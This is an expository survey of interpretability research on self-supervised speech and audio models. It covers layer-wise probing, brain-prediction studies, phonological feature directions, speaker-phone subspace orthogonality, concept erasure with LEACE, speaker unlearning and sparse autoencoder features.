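Phoneme identity is the feature most clearly learned through training. Pitch and phone boundaries can already be decoded after 100 updates, when the network is nearly untrained, so much of the boundary score may come from the architecture and the sound itself. The study did not include a model trained on non-speech sounds, which could settle this. The stress result is the least certain because it is based on 600 clips totaling less than five minutes.

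The team tested whether these models learn prosody before speech sounds, as infants arguably do, and found that they don't. Phone boundaries, which belong to the speech sounds, are among the earliest properties to become decodable, while HuBERT's score for stress, a prosodic property, was still rising after 50,000 updates. The order better fits another account, in which properties closer to the acoustic signal become decodable earlier.

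Pitch in hertz is a surface property, while pitch relative to a speaker's range is more abstract. In HuBERT, the R² for pitch in hertz fell from 0.89 in the first layer to about 0.69 in the eighth. But whether a pitch is high or low for the speaker was easiest to decode in the middle layers, where the vectors seem to describe pitch partly in relation to the speaker's own range.

HuBERT's two training rounds also show the effect of the target. After 250,000 updates, phoneme identity was most decodable at layer 5 in the first round and at layer 9 in the second. The second round starts afresh with a different target, so this is a difference between two separately trained networks. At the end of the first round, the best layer led by less than 0.002 in a single training run, so averages over several layers are safer evidence. The average for layers 10 to 12 was 0.61 at the end of the first round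 and 0.74 at the end of the second, while the average for layers 1 to 3 was nearly the same.

Dutch models show a similar pattern for higher levels of language. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* examines nine levels of structure in six models trained on 831 hours of Dutch, with two training runs for each kind of model. In wav2vec 2.0 and first-round HuBERT, acoustic information peaked first, followed by phones, syllables and words as a group, and then grammar. One wav2vec 2.0 model overtook the non-speech baseline on most linguistic measures at around 10,000 updates, but needed about 25,000 for parts of speech and 50,000 for grammatical dependencies.

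The levels don't always develop in order from lowest to highest. Information about word meaning sometimes developed before information about word form, and in second-round HuBERT the levels developed largely in parallel. All the test recordings came from one male audiobook narrator, which keeps differences between voices from distorting the comparison, but these recordings can't show how far the curves hold for other speakers.

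### When there is no audio encoder

Gemma-4-12B has no audio encoder in front of its language model. Its software cuts the waveform into frames of 640 samples, or 40 milliseconds, and one linear map converts each frame to the language model's vector size. All further processing happens in the language model's 48 layers. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* uses TIMIT recordings to show at which of these layers speech properties become decodable.

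A linear probe can recover almost no pitch or phone information from the map alone. The R² for pitch (on a logarithmic scale) is −0.02, no better than always guessing the average, and macro-F1 for 57 phone classes is 0.04. Four layers later, the R² for pitch is 0.93. The R² for loudness peaks at 0.94 in layer 5, and macro-F1 for phone identity peaks at 0.646 in layer 11. Phone probes with shuffled labels stayed near a macro-F1 of 0.015. The sequence from acoustic to phonetic information therefore doesn't depend on a dedicated speech encoder, at least in this one model.

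Frames of 40 milliseconds often span two phones, which could have blurred the result, so the researchers repeated the phone probe on frames in which one phone filled at least 80% of the time. The curves were almost identical. They also tested whether layer 11 encodes anything about words beyond changes of sound. A probe distinguished frames at the start of a word from frames at phone changes inside a word with a macro-F1 of 0.85, compared with 0.43 for always choosing the more common answer. The probe may have relied on stress or on sounds typical of word beginnings, so this is weaker evidence that the layer represents words as units than the score suggests.

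The later layers differ sharply in what remains decodable:

| Property | Best layer | Layer 24 | Layer 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch (R²) | 0.93 (layer 4) | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Speaker, among known speakers (accuracy) | 99.7% (layer 6) | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Phone identity (macro-F1) | 0.646 (layer 11) | 0.13 | 0.08 |

Gender, unlike phones, remained easy to decode through the last layer. The probes can't establish that the model converts sounds to words by about layer 12 and then drops the phones. The phone probes read one frame at a time, and the information may have spread to other positions or taken a form that a linear probe misses. The researchers also supplied audio without any instruction. Asking for a transcript might keep phones decodable into later layers, but nobody has tested this on the model.

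### Sound-alikes and synonyms

Whether speech models represent meaning is more disputed. A word's sound and meaning always come together, so a model that recognises only the sound of "dog" will still treat every "dog" alike. In *Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic*, Choi, Pasad and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two using pairs of words that sound similar but differ in meaning, like "dog" and "dig", and pairs that are related in meaning but sound different, like "dog" and "puppy".

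One study found that near-homophones had more similar representations than synonyms in every layer of six speech models, including wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM. Synonyms were somewhat more similar than random pairs. The researchers took synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database, and counted two words as near-homophones if at most 40% of their phonemes had to change to turn one into the other. They cut single words out of audiobook recordings, ran each through the model alone, averaged the vectors for its frames, and measured the similarity of two words by the angle between their averaged vectors.

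This establishes that sound dominates the distances between word vectors, which matters in practice because many systems group such vectors into units by distance. It doesn't settle whether the models contain little information about meaning, since Choi and colleagues point out that the presence of information is distinct from the distances between representations. Huo and Dunbar criticize this test specifically, arguing that irrelevant dimensions can mask a property when vectors are compared by angle.

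The choice of word pairs also favours sound over meaning. Only the closest 0.1% of random pairs count as near-homophones, whereas the test for synonyms is loose. For example, one WordNet group contains "study", "learn", "read" and "take", which are interchangeable only in a particular sense, and a word cut out of its sentence doesn't show which sense the speaker intended. But WordNet's synonyms share a part of speech and random pairs often don't, so the synonyms' small advantage over random pairs may come partly from grammar. The Dutch study avoids this problem by comparing words only within one part of speech.

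Homophones provide the reverse test, because if a model's vectors distinguish two words that sound the same, sound alone can't be the reason. The Dutch models distinguished homophones better than the model trained on non-speech sounds. But most of the pairs were forms of the same word, such as a noun's singular and plural or a verb's present and past, and telling these apart takes grammar more than meaning. Speakers may also pronounce homophones slightly differently, so the models could still be using sound.

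The evidence for meaning in the 2021 profiles is similarity to word vectors from text, but this similarity may reflect only word identity. Each word has a fixed GloVe vector, so a method that fits weights may find a correlation with GloVe even in a representation of pure sound. Pasad and colleagues also computed the correlations in that study on the same data they had used to fit the weights, though they later found similar trends with separate test data. More recent work by Huo and Dunbar answers part of the objection, because words remained decodable after they had removed short sequences of phonemes, but recognising a word as a unit is not the same as representing its meaning. They also note that HuBERT's training doesn't obviously require the model to recognise whole words, as its hidden stretches can be as short as 200 milliseconds, or about three phonemes.

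Success on tasks that seem to need understanding is also weak evidence that a speech model represents meaning. Fluent Speech Commands contains 30,000 spoken commands, and the task is to identify which of 31 actions the speaker wants. Classifiers on frozen speech models had reached over 99% accuracy. Choi and colleagues gave a simple decision tree only the counts of the words in each command, and it reached 100%. The tree had the correct words, whereas a speech model must first recognise them, so we can learn little about the models from the comparison. But it shows that a perfect score on this collection requires no knowledge of word meaning.

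### Sentence meaning in 76 languages

Translation is a better way to separate sound from meaning, because a sentence and its translation usually sound quite different. In *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?*, Krahn and Fosler-Lussier (2026) tested eight multilingual encoders and the English-only WavLM Base+. They report that earlier work, such as *What Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Know About Words?* (2023), had already found sentence-level meaning beyond word identity, in agreement with human similarity judgements, but mostly in monolingual models.

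Researchers averaged the encoder's frames for each recording into one vector and trained a linear map from it to the vector that a text model, SONAR, computes for the English version of the sentence. They then tested whether the text vector nearest to a new recording's mapped vector belonged to the right sentence. One of the two collections they used, FLEURS, has several speakers and 350 test sentences per language, so a random guess would be right about 0.3% of the time. With the best encoder, w2v-BERT 2.0, the nearest vector was correct 36% of the time on average across 39 languages other than English when each language had its own map. Using one map for all the languages raised this to 47%.

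This result may only partly reflect meaning in the encoder, because a map trained on Turkish recordings can learn to match patterns of sound with English meanings even if the encoder represents only sound. WavLM Base+ shows the size of this effect. It was trained only on English but still reached 13% on other languages, compared with 0.38% for a random version.

A stricter test trains the map without one language and then evaluates it on that language. The largest OmniASR encoder, with 6.5 billion parameters, scored 33% on languages the map wasn't trained on, compared with 30% when each language had its own map. The shared map had more training data, which explains some of its advantage, but it can't have learned the left-out language's words from examples.

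Names of people and places often sound alike across languages, so they could serve as a shortcut. To remove it, Krahn and Fosler-Lussier replaced the names in the text with phrases such as "the place". w2v-BERT 2.0 still found 33% of the sentences in a language new to the map, and the large OmniASR encoder found 31%, compared with 6% for WavLM. Related languages also share ordinary words, which the test doesn't exclude. Even so, this is the strongest evidence here that some speech encoders represent meaning in a form partly shared between languages, without having been trained on text.

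The information is distributed very unevenly across languages. Accuracy with separate maps rose from 14% with the smallest OmniASR encoder to 68% with the largest for languages with plenty of recorded speech, but only from 6% to 12% for those with little. As the number of layers grew from 24 to 128, the best layer for sentence meaning moved only from 14 to 28, and the layers after it did not help with this task.

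Training on transcripts had a much larger effect than model size. It raised the accuracy of the largest OmniASR encoder from 30% to between 76% and 82%, depending on the version. A map trained on other languages reached only 57% with the best version, so much of the gain was specific to each language.

Recordings by a single speaker can greatly overstate an encoder's quality. Even WavLM reached 48% on the second collection, which consists of Bible readings with one reader per language. Maps trained on other languages scored far lower, which suggests that the separate maps had relied on regularities of a single voice and recording set-up.

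### Comparing layers with the brain

Neuroscientists use speech models to predict brain activity, and the results give evidence about what the layers contain. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. In *Self-supervised models of audio effectively explain human cortical responses to speech*, Vaidya, Jain and Huth (2022) used fMRI recordings, sampled every two seconds, of six people who had listened to more than five hours of spoken stories. For every voxel and every layer, they fitted a linear regression that predicts the voxel's response from the layer's activations. They then measured the correlation between predicted and actual responses to a held-out ten-minute story.

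HuBERT's ninth layer predicted activity across the cortex better than any other speech layer. It did nearly as well as a set of word vectors that represent meaning, although HuBERT was trained without text. Lower layers better predicted activity in the primary auditory cortex, which processes the acoustic properties of sound, while upper-middle layers better predicted activity in the angular gyrus and precuneus, which other studies associate with meaning.

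A good prediction doesn't reveal which information produced it. Vaidya and colleagues therefore asked how much of the explained variance two predictors share:

shared = r²(A) + r²(B) − r²(A and B together)

In an invented example, layer 9 explains 4% of a voxel's variance, word vectors explain 5%, and the two together explain 6%, so 3% is shared. In the real data, measurements of how the speaker articulates each phoneme explained little or nothing that layer 9 didn't also explain. Layer 9 shared most of its explained variance with the word vectors, much more than layer 1 did. This overlap may reflect meaning, but it could also rest on sound, because the sounds of a passage and the meanings of its words change together.

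Oota, Çelik and colleagues (2023), in *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics*, tested this by comparing three text models with two speech models, wav2vec 2.0 and a small Whisper model. They removed properties such as the number of phonemes, the spectrogram and the pairs of neighbouring phones from the activations, using the same kind of regression and subtraction that Huo and Dunbar used for phonemes. They then used what was left to predict the fMRI responses of six people who both read and listened to the same stories.

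After the removal, the speech models could no longer predict activity in late language regions, including the angular gyrus, though they still predicted early auditory regions well. The text models' predictions remained significant in the late language regions but got worse in the sensory ones. The speech models' failure therefore can't be explained by the removal leaving every model unable to predict late language regions.

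The speech models may still represent some meaning. Some of the properties that Oota and colleagues call low-level are quite informative about words. Their list of neighbouring phones distinguishes 858 pairs, and knowing which pairs occur in two seconds of speech is often enough to guess the words. If a speech model's information about meaning is tied to word form, subtracting the form may also remove that information.

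The two brain studies also differ in their inputs and models. Vaidya and colleagues gave their models 64 seconds of sound at a time. Oota and colleagues used separate clips of about two seconds, which offer little context for working out meaning, though they also extracted activations from windows of 16 to 64 seconds. They did not include HuBERT, whose ninth layer gave the best predictions in the earlier study.

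## How are speech sounds and speakers arranged inside a model, and can one be removed?

A layer profile shows which layer of a network a property is easiest to decode from, but not how that layer's vectors encode it. The arrangement of these vectors matters for removing one property, such as the speaker's identity, while keeping another, such as the words.

The simplest arrangement is a direction. The vocal folds vibrate in voiced consonants such as [b], [d] and [z], but not in voiceless ones such as [p], [t] and [s] (linguists write phones in square brackets). To find a voicing direction, researchers average a layer's activations over many voiced consonants, do the same for voiceless ones, and subtract:

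v = average(voiced) − average(voiceless)

If both groups contain a similar mix of speakers and tongue positions, those differences largely cancel, and voicing is most of what remains.

### Arithmetic with speech sounds

Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d] - [t] + [p]*, tested whether such directions carry over from one pair of phones to another. Speakers make [d] and [t] with the tongue tip behind the teeth, and [b] and [p] with the lips. Within each pair, the main difference is voicing. If voicing is a direction, then

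[b] ≈ [p] + ([d] − [t])

The researchers tested the large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, all trained on English, with recordings of English sentences from TIMIT and words from 95 other languages. A database of phone properties supplied 236 sets of four phones for English and 468 for the other languages. The sets covered 19 properties, including nasality and lip rounding.

A set passed if the computed vector's similarity to real examples of [b] was higher than the average similarity of other phones to those examples, but lower than the similarity between two real examples of [b].

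| Representation | Sets passed, English | Sets passed, 95 other languages |
|---|---|---|
| WavLM | 92% | 93% |
| HuBERT | 94% | 45% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 61% | 39% |
| Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients | 19% | 19% |
| Mel spectrogram | 0% | 0% |

About two thirds of the sets from other languages include a phone that English lacks, so WavLM's 93% can't come from having learned a list of English sounds. But the advantage over plain acoustic descriptions is smaller than the table suggests. When the researchers cut each phone out of the recording before computing the cepstral coefficients, the coefficients passed 67% of the English sets and 50% of the others, more than HuBERT's 45%. So some of the arithmetic already holds in the sound itself.

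The test is also easy to pass. [p] is probably more like [b] than the average phone is, so a set might pass even if the voicing direction contributed little. A stricter test checks whether [b] − [p] points the same way as [d] − [t]. The speech models again did better than the acoustic descriptions, but they now did best at middle layers, whereas HuBERT and WavLM had done best at the last layer in the first test. The evidence that the directions exist is therefore stronger than the evidence about which layer shows them most clearly.

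Choi, Yeo and colleagues then added the directions, scaled from −5 to 5 times their length, to the activations for single phones in WavLM's last layer. A vocoder, which is a separate network, turned the altered activations back into sound. For each of the eight properties they tested, the linked acoustic measurement moved gradually in the direction phonetics predicts. As they added more voicing to a [b], the sound of vibrating vocal folds started earlier, eventually before the sound of the lips opening. Adding the rounding direction lowered the resonances of the vowel [i] ("ee"), although English has no rounded version of it.

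The arithmetic has limits. Measurements levelled off for consonants that were already voiced. In wav2vec 2.0's late layers, all vectors point in nearly the same direction, which leaves little room for contrasts. A single pair of phones also gives a poor estimate of a direction, so [d] minus [t] is a rough voicing direction mixed with other contrasts. The cosine similarity between a direction computed from one pair and the one computed from all suitable phones was only about 0.5, however many recordings of the pair were used. A few hundred examples of varied phones brought it close to 1.

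The edits also don't show that WavLM uses these directions. They came after its last layer, so only the vocoder responded to them.

A single frame also holds information about neighbouring phones. In *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026), largely the same team computed separate voicing directions for the previous, current and next phone, all from the current phone's middle frame. The three were nearly at right angles, so "this phone is voiced" and "the previous phone was voiced" don't get confused. As a recording moved from one phone to the next, the match with the "next phone" direction fell while the match with the "current phone" direction rose. On average, the two crossed at the boundary marked by human annotators.

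In *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping* (July 2026), Bharadwaj, Choi and colleagues used the directions to build a phone recogniser. The recogniser measures how far each frame extends along every direction and picks the phone whose known properties match best. Estimating the directions takes less than a minute of labelled speech, and the recogniser can output phones that were absent from that speech.

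A companion method finds phone boundaries from changes in the same measurements, with help from a spectrogram. It scored an average of 72.0 out of 100 across seven unfamiliar collections, including accented, disordered and non-English speech, while the best network fine-tuned on the same English recordings scored 69.2. On English recordings like those in training, the fine-tuned network scored 89.6 and the companion method 80.0. The method's score on the unfamiliar collections is good evidence that the directions hold beyond the data used to estimate them.

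### Speakers and phones at right angles

A set of directions spans a subspace, which contains every vector made by adding those directions in any amounts. Two subspaces are orthogonal if every direction in one is at right angles to every direction in the other. Removing one then leaves the other unchanged.

Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023), in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, examined how speakers and phones are arranged in models that learn by predicting upcoming frames. They averaged the activations for each of 40 speakers and each of 39 phones, then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the speaker averages vary most and those along which the phone averages vary most. In the largest model, the similarity between each of the top 20 speaker directions and its closest phone direction averaged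 0.13, where 0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction.

They then removed the speaker directions. For an activation z and a direction v of length 1, the formula is

z′ = z − (zᵀv)v

which subtracts the part of z that lies along v. After they had removed all 40 directions, the error rate of a linear speaker probe rose from 0.45% to 82.30%, while that of a phone probe hardly changed (25.18% to 25.37%). Liu and colleagues conclude that this eliminates nearly all speaker information. But the probe still named the right speaker 17.7% of the time, and guessing among 40 people would succeed 2.5% of the time. With directions estimated from 251 other people, it was still right 34.5% of the time.

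Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*, extended the test to HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 and three other transformer models. They removed speaker directions one at a time and found that most of the variation between phones survived in every trained model. An untrained HuBERT also scored fairly high in its last layers, so training doesn't account for all of the effect. Within each trained model, phone decoding tended to be better in layers where the speaker and phone subspaces were more orthogonal. No single model showed a reliable link between orthogonality and speaker decoding.

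Orthogonality alone doesn't guarantee that speaker information can be removed. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) also measured how much information about a property remains outside its estimated subspace. In HuBERT's eleventh layer, the best methods found a phone subspace that contained nearly all the phone information. For speakers, every method failed when the probe had to identify people whose recordings weren't used to estimate the subspace.

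The likely reason is that a language has a fixed set of phones, while new voices keep appearing. Estimating the subspace from 1,172 speakers instead of 40 helped only a little. Enlarging it to as many as 700 directions removed more speaker information, but the larger subspace also contained phone information. Phone decoding held up until Naowarat and colleagues had removed about 500 directions. They conclude that one can't remove all linear speaker information without harming phone recognition.

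Some voice characteristics have their own direction in a model's activations. Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper (2026), in *Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features*, averaged WavLM's sixth-layer activations over each recording and found that the direction of greatest variation follows pitch and gender. Moving along it shifted the average pitch of resynthesised speech between 100 and 300 hertz, while loudness changed by only about 5 decibels. The direction also correlated with jitter, the small irregularities in a voice's pitch, but moving along it did not change jitter systematically, so a direction that correlates with a property doesn't necessarily control it.

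### Erasing a property to see whether it matters

Linear erasure removes the directions that let a linear probe predict a property. Researchers then train a new probe to check whether the property is gone, and measure the model's performance on its main task again. This is called amnesic probing when the aim is to learn whether the model uses the property. Researchers need to compare any drop in performance with the drop from erasing the same number of random directions, because almost any damage to a network lowers its performance.

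Early amnesic probing used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear probe, removes the directions the probe relies on, and repeats with a new probe on what is left. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, used INLP to erase part-of-speech information from the text model BERT. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions, but a probe could still do better than always choosing the most common part of speech. With so many dimensions removed, a drop in performance could have many causes.

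Their own method rests on a proof. Under the usual training losses, a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. A linear probe's loss on individual vectors is never lower than its loss on the class averages alone, and if the averages coincide, there is nothing to tell apart. LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the activations:

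r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall average. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P keeps only the part that correlates with the property, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. The formula subtracts the result from the original vector.

In BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. The layer where erasing parts of speech did the most damage depended on the method used, and was layer 6 with INLP but layer 11 with LEACE.

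A nonlinear probe can still tell two groups apart when their average activations are equal. Suppose one number in the activation is always 0 for men and either −1 or +1, equally often, for women. Both averages are 0, so a standard linear probe learns to give everyone the same probability. A nonlinear probe can square the number and separate the groups perfectly. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can block every nonlinear probe without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

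### Gender in speech recognisers

Krishnan and colleagues used LEACE to erase gender information from speech recognisers. On audiobooks, this barely changed wav2vec 2.0's error rate but noticeably raised HuBERT's. On TIMIT, whose recordings differ from the recognisers' training data, the error rate rose from 23.96% to 24.18% for wav2vec 2.0 and from 19.23% to 21.57% for HuBERT.

After each erasure, a small nonlinear probe could still detect gender, especially in the early layers. Those layers also restored gender to a form that a linear probe could read, but the last two did not. A linear step converts the last layer's output into written symbols, so Krishnan and colleagues argue that any nonlinear trace of gender left in that layer does not affect the transcript.

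The same study probed ten evenly spaced frames of each recording separately and found why gender is easier to erase late in the network. In the last four layers of both recognisers, gender could be decoded almost only from the first and last frames, which often contain silence. One explanation is that attention moves this information to the edges, where it doesn't interfere with information about the words. A probe on the average of all frames can't reveal this, because its score stays high even though gender is almost impossible to decode linearly from most individual frames.

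HuBERT's larger rise in errors is hard to interpret because the study did not erase random directions for comparison.

The study doesn't show whether erasure would make a recogniser fairer either, because it doesn't report separate error rates for men and women. An experiment with text gives reason for caution. Belrose and colleagues predicted people's professions from BERT's activations for their biographies and compared how often the prediction was right for women and for men in each profession. Erasing gender cut the typical gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but when they retrained the classifier on the erased activations, the gap rose again to 0.158.

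### What a model's activations reveal about a speaker

*A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (Chiu, Fung and colleagues, 2025) probed six attributes in eleven models with a probe that had one hidden layer. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer for three of the models, with the layer in brackets. Layer 0 is the output of the convolution layers.

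| Attribute | HuBERT Base (12 layers) | wav2vec 2.0 Large (24 layers) | WavLM Large (24 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker, among up to 1,327 | 76.8% (0) | 96.0% (19) | 98.7% (3) |
| Gender | 98.8% (4) | 99.4% (19) | 99.4% (4) |
| Pitch, three levels | 92.6% (1) | 94.1% (1) | 93.6% (3) |
| Speaking rate, three levels | 85.0% (9) | 86.4% (15) | 86.8% (20) |
| Loudness, three levels | 67.6% (4) | 73.4% (19) | 72.7% (3) |
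| Emotion, eight classes | 92.3% (11) | 95.0% (15) | 95.7% (10) |

Using only late layers does not reliably protect privacy. In several large models, speaker identification accuracy dipped in the middle layers and rose again later. Gender stayed easy to decode at every layer. In Gemma-4-12B, which has no audio encoder, speaker identity became harder to decode with depth, but *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* reports that dialect region was most decodable at layer 10, later than speaker identity or recorded sex.

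The emotion scores are less impressive than they look because about 84% of the recordings come from collections in which every clip is labeled "neutral". Always answering "neutral" would therefore be right most of the time. The same people also appear in both the training and test data, which can inflate every score except the one for speaker identity.

Systems designed to hide the speaker face the same difficulty. *LiveAnon* (2026) describes a tool that disguises voices in real time. The tool first uses a speech recogniser to convert speech into a representation meant to carry the content. A linear probe on that representation identified the right speaker out of 40 in 28.75% of cases, more than ten times the rate of guessing. This figure applies to an intermediate step and doesn't measure how well the disguised voice protects the speaker.

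### Making a recogniser forget a person

People may also want a company to remove their recordings' influence from a trained model. Retraining without the recordings is expensive, so unlearning methods try to reach the same result by adjusting the existing model. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR*, Ok, Han and colleagues (2026) tried to use unlearning to remove the influence of five speakers from a HuBERT recogniser trained on about 100.

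The researchers attached a small speaker classifier to the sixth layer and located the cluster that each of the five speakers' recordings formed there. They then trained the model to move those recordings away from the clusters, while continuing to train it to transcribe the other 95 speakers. To test the result, they used a linear classifier to predict from the activations whether a speaker had been in the training data. The test used new recordings of the same people, so the classifier could not succeed by recognising memorised clips.

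| Model | Attack accuracy, 5 forgotten speakers | Attack accuracy, 95 others | WER, forgotten speakers | WER, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.1% | 70.4% | 8.90% | 7.75% |
| Retrained without the five | 52.7% | 69.8% | 11.05% | 7.43% |
| After unlearning | 52.6% | 74.8% | 9.55% | 7.60% |

For the five speakers, the attack did no better than it did on a model that had not been trained on their speech, and the recogniser still transcribed them well. A cruder method, which trains the model to mistranscribe the forgotten speakers, raised the error rate on their speech to 99.61%.

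The method hides whether someone's recordings were in the training data, but it doesn't make the voice anonymous. In the early layers, the attack was right more than 80% of the time even on the model retrained without the five speakers, so it was picking up differences between voices rather than traces of training. The test also covers only five people and a linear attacker, and a nonlinear one might find more. For the 95 speakers who remained, the attack's accuracy rose from 70.4% to 74.8%, so their presence in the training data became easier to detect. Ok and colleagues count high accuracy on this group as a sign that the unlearning was well targeted.

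## Can single neurons and learned features be given meanings?

Probing and erasure start with a property that researchers have already named, such as voicing or gender. Researchers can also start with a unit inside the network and work out what it responds to. Some start with neurons, the individual numbers in an activation vector.

### Describing neurons in words

Wu, Lin and Weng (2024), in *AND*, automated this work with a method called Audio Network Dissection. They applied it to networks that classify everyday sounds, using ESC-50, a collection of 2,000 clips in 50 classes such as "cow" and "pouring water". The audio language model SALMONN captioned every clip. For each neuron, the software then selected the clips with the highest and lowest activations, and a text model, Llama 2, summarised what the captions in each group had in common. The last step removes any point from the high-activation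 summary that also appears in the low-activation one. For example, if all the clips are free of noise, "clear sound" appears in both summaries and is removed because it doesn't help identify what the neuron responds to.

The output layer can be used to check the method, because each neuron there stands for one known class. For each neuron, the method chose among the 50 class names by comparing the neuron's activations across all clips with the similarity of each clip's caption to the class name. It chose correctly for all 50 output neurons of AST, a transformer trained on labelled sounds, and for 58% of those of BEATs, a self-supervised network with only its last layer trained on the 50 classes. BEATs also misclassified more clips than AST, and wrong output activations make the labelling less accurate.

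Neurons in the middle layers have no known meanings to compare the summaries with. Wu and colleagues, who designed the method, tried using crowd workers to rate the summaries but found the results unsatisfactory. They then rated the summaries for 120 neurons themselves, giving a modest average of 3.5 out of 5.

A neuron's description is more convincing if it predicts what happens when the neuron is switched off. For each class, Wu and colleagues switched off all the neurons in AST whose descriptions mentioned that class, about 2,800 on average. The network's confidence score fell by 10.7 for that class and by 6.8 for the others. Switching off 3,000 random neurons lowered both by 13.5. The neurons described as relating to a class mattered more for that class, but switching them off also lowered the scores for other classes substantially. In BEATs with only its last layer trained, the two drops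 were 0.65 and 0.55, so the effect was hardly specific to the class.

### Neurons that prefer one class

Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, used labelled clips instead of captions. They studied M2D, a self-supervised model of general sound with 36,864 neurons in 12 layers. For each neuron, they computed the share of clips in every class that activate it, rescaled these shares so that they add up to 1, and took the entropy:

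−Σ p(c) log p(c)

A neuron's entropy is 0 if it responds to a single class, 0.69 if it responds equally to two classes, and 3.91 if it responds equally to all 50 classes of ESC-50. Kawamura and colleagues kept the 1% or 2% of neurons with the lowest entropy and assigned them to the classes that activated them most often.

M2D, which was trained without class labels, had specific neurons for nearly every class in eight collections of speech, music and other sounds. The same architecture trained on labelled sounds covered 87% of the classes on average, but only 49% when the classes combined a speaker's gender and nationality. The selection rule always keeps the most selective neurons, even if none is very selective, so the difference between the models is more informative than M2D's coverage alone. An untrained network would also have been a useful baseline.

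Silencing neurons gave mixed results. On acted emotional speech, Kawamura and colleagues silenced 22 neurons that anger and happiness shared. Recognition of both emotions got worse, while recognition of other emotions changed little. Silencing 22 random neurons had smaller, scattered effects. On music, they silenced 26 neurons that classical and jazz shared, and reported better recognition of country and pop. They suggest that the classifier had relied too heavily on these neurons. The neurons do affect classification, but the music result is no evidence that recognising classical or jazz requires them.

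### Why one neuron responds to unrelated sounds

Kawamura and colleagues compared neurons specific to particular sounds across two collections of everyday sounds. Neurons specific to coughing in one collection overlapped more with the dog neurons in the other than with its coughing neurons. Similarly, train neurons overlapped more with the other collection's wind neurons than with its train neurons.

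One explanation is that these sounds are related acoustically, though not in meaning. Some coughs resemble barks, and outdoor recordings of trains often contain wind. Such a neuron may respond to a single kind of sound that the class labels split in two.

Another explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more properties than it has neurons. For example, a layer with two neurons could represent a cough as (1, 0), a siren as (0, 1) and rain as (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron would respond to coughs and rain, and the second to sirens and rain. A fainter cough and a fainter siren together would also give (0.7, 0.7), but the scheme works as long as coughs and sirens rarely occur together. Under this hypothesis, each property has its own direction in the layer, but most directions don't line up with a neuron.

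Training also affects how consistently neurons respond to one kind of sound. Wu and colleagues grouped caption sentences into 11 topics and counted a neuron as uninterpretable if fewer than four of its top clips shared a topic. The share of uninterpretable neurons fell with depth in AST but stayed level in BEATs when they trained only its last layer. When they trained all of BEATs on labelled sounds, its deeper neurons became more consistent.

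### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder tries to find directions such as the one for rain. It consists of an encoder, which computes how strongly each feature is active in an activation vector x, and a decoder, which rebuilds the vector from those strengths:

f(x) = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b to make the reconstruction error as small as possible:

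L = ‖x − x̂‖²

In the example with two neurons, an autoencoder without a rain feature needs both the cough and the siren feature to rebuild (0.7, 0.7). If k is 1, it can use only one of them and the error is large, so training favours a separate direction for rain. Instead of TopK, older designs use a function that sets negative values to zero, and they add a penalty on the sum of the strengths to the loss. The variants differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity, as *Steering dense music retrieval with open-vocabulary concept discovery* (2026) explains. The loss measures only how well the autoencoder reconstructs its input from few features, not whether a person can interpret those features or whether the network uses them.

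*AudioSAE* uses "8 times expansion, k = 50". A vector of 768 numbers therefore has 8 × 768 = 6,144 possible features, and the encoder and decoder have about 4.7 million weights each. About 50 features (0.8%) are active in a typical frame. The decoder multiplies each active feature's direction, a list of 768 numbers, by the feature's strength and adds up the results. The limit of 50 is an average because this version applies it to a whole batch. For the two-second sentence about the beads, which has 100 frames, it keeps the 5,000 highest of 614,400 values, so a complex frame can have more than 50 active features and a silent one fewer.

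### Features in Whisper and HuBERT

*AudioSAE*, from Huawei, trained a separate autoencoder on each of the 12 encoder layers of a small Whisper model and of HuBERT. Each autoencoder processed about 2,800 hours of audio, roughly 40% speech, 45% music and 15% other sounds.

If the features reflect the structure of the network, a second autoencoder that starts from different random weights should find most of them again. To check this, the team recorded the frames in which each feature is active. The overlap of two features is the number of frames in which both are active, divided by the number in which at least one is. Two features match if their overlap is above 0.5. For example, if one feature is active in 100 frames and another in 120, and 80 of these frames are shared, the overlap is 80/140, or 0.57, so they match. The table gives the share of HuBERT's 6,144 features that have a match in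 the second autoencoder, calculated from the published counts.

| Test recordings | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 7% | 29% | 48% | 70% | 51% |
| Sound events | 7% | 23% | 37% | 44% | 30% |
| Music | 6% | 25% | 41% | 55% | 37% |

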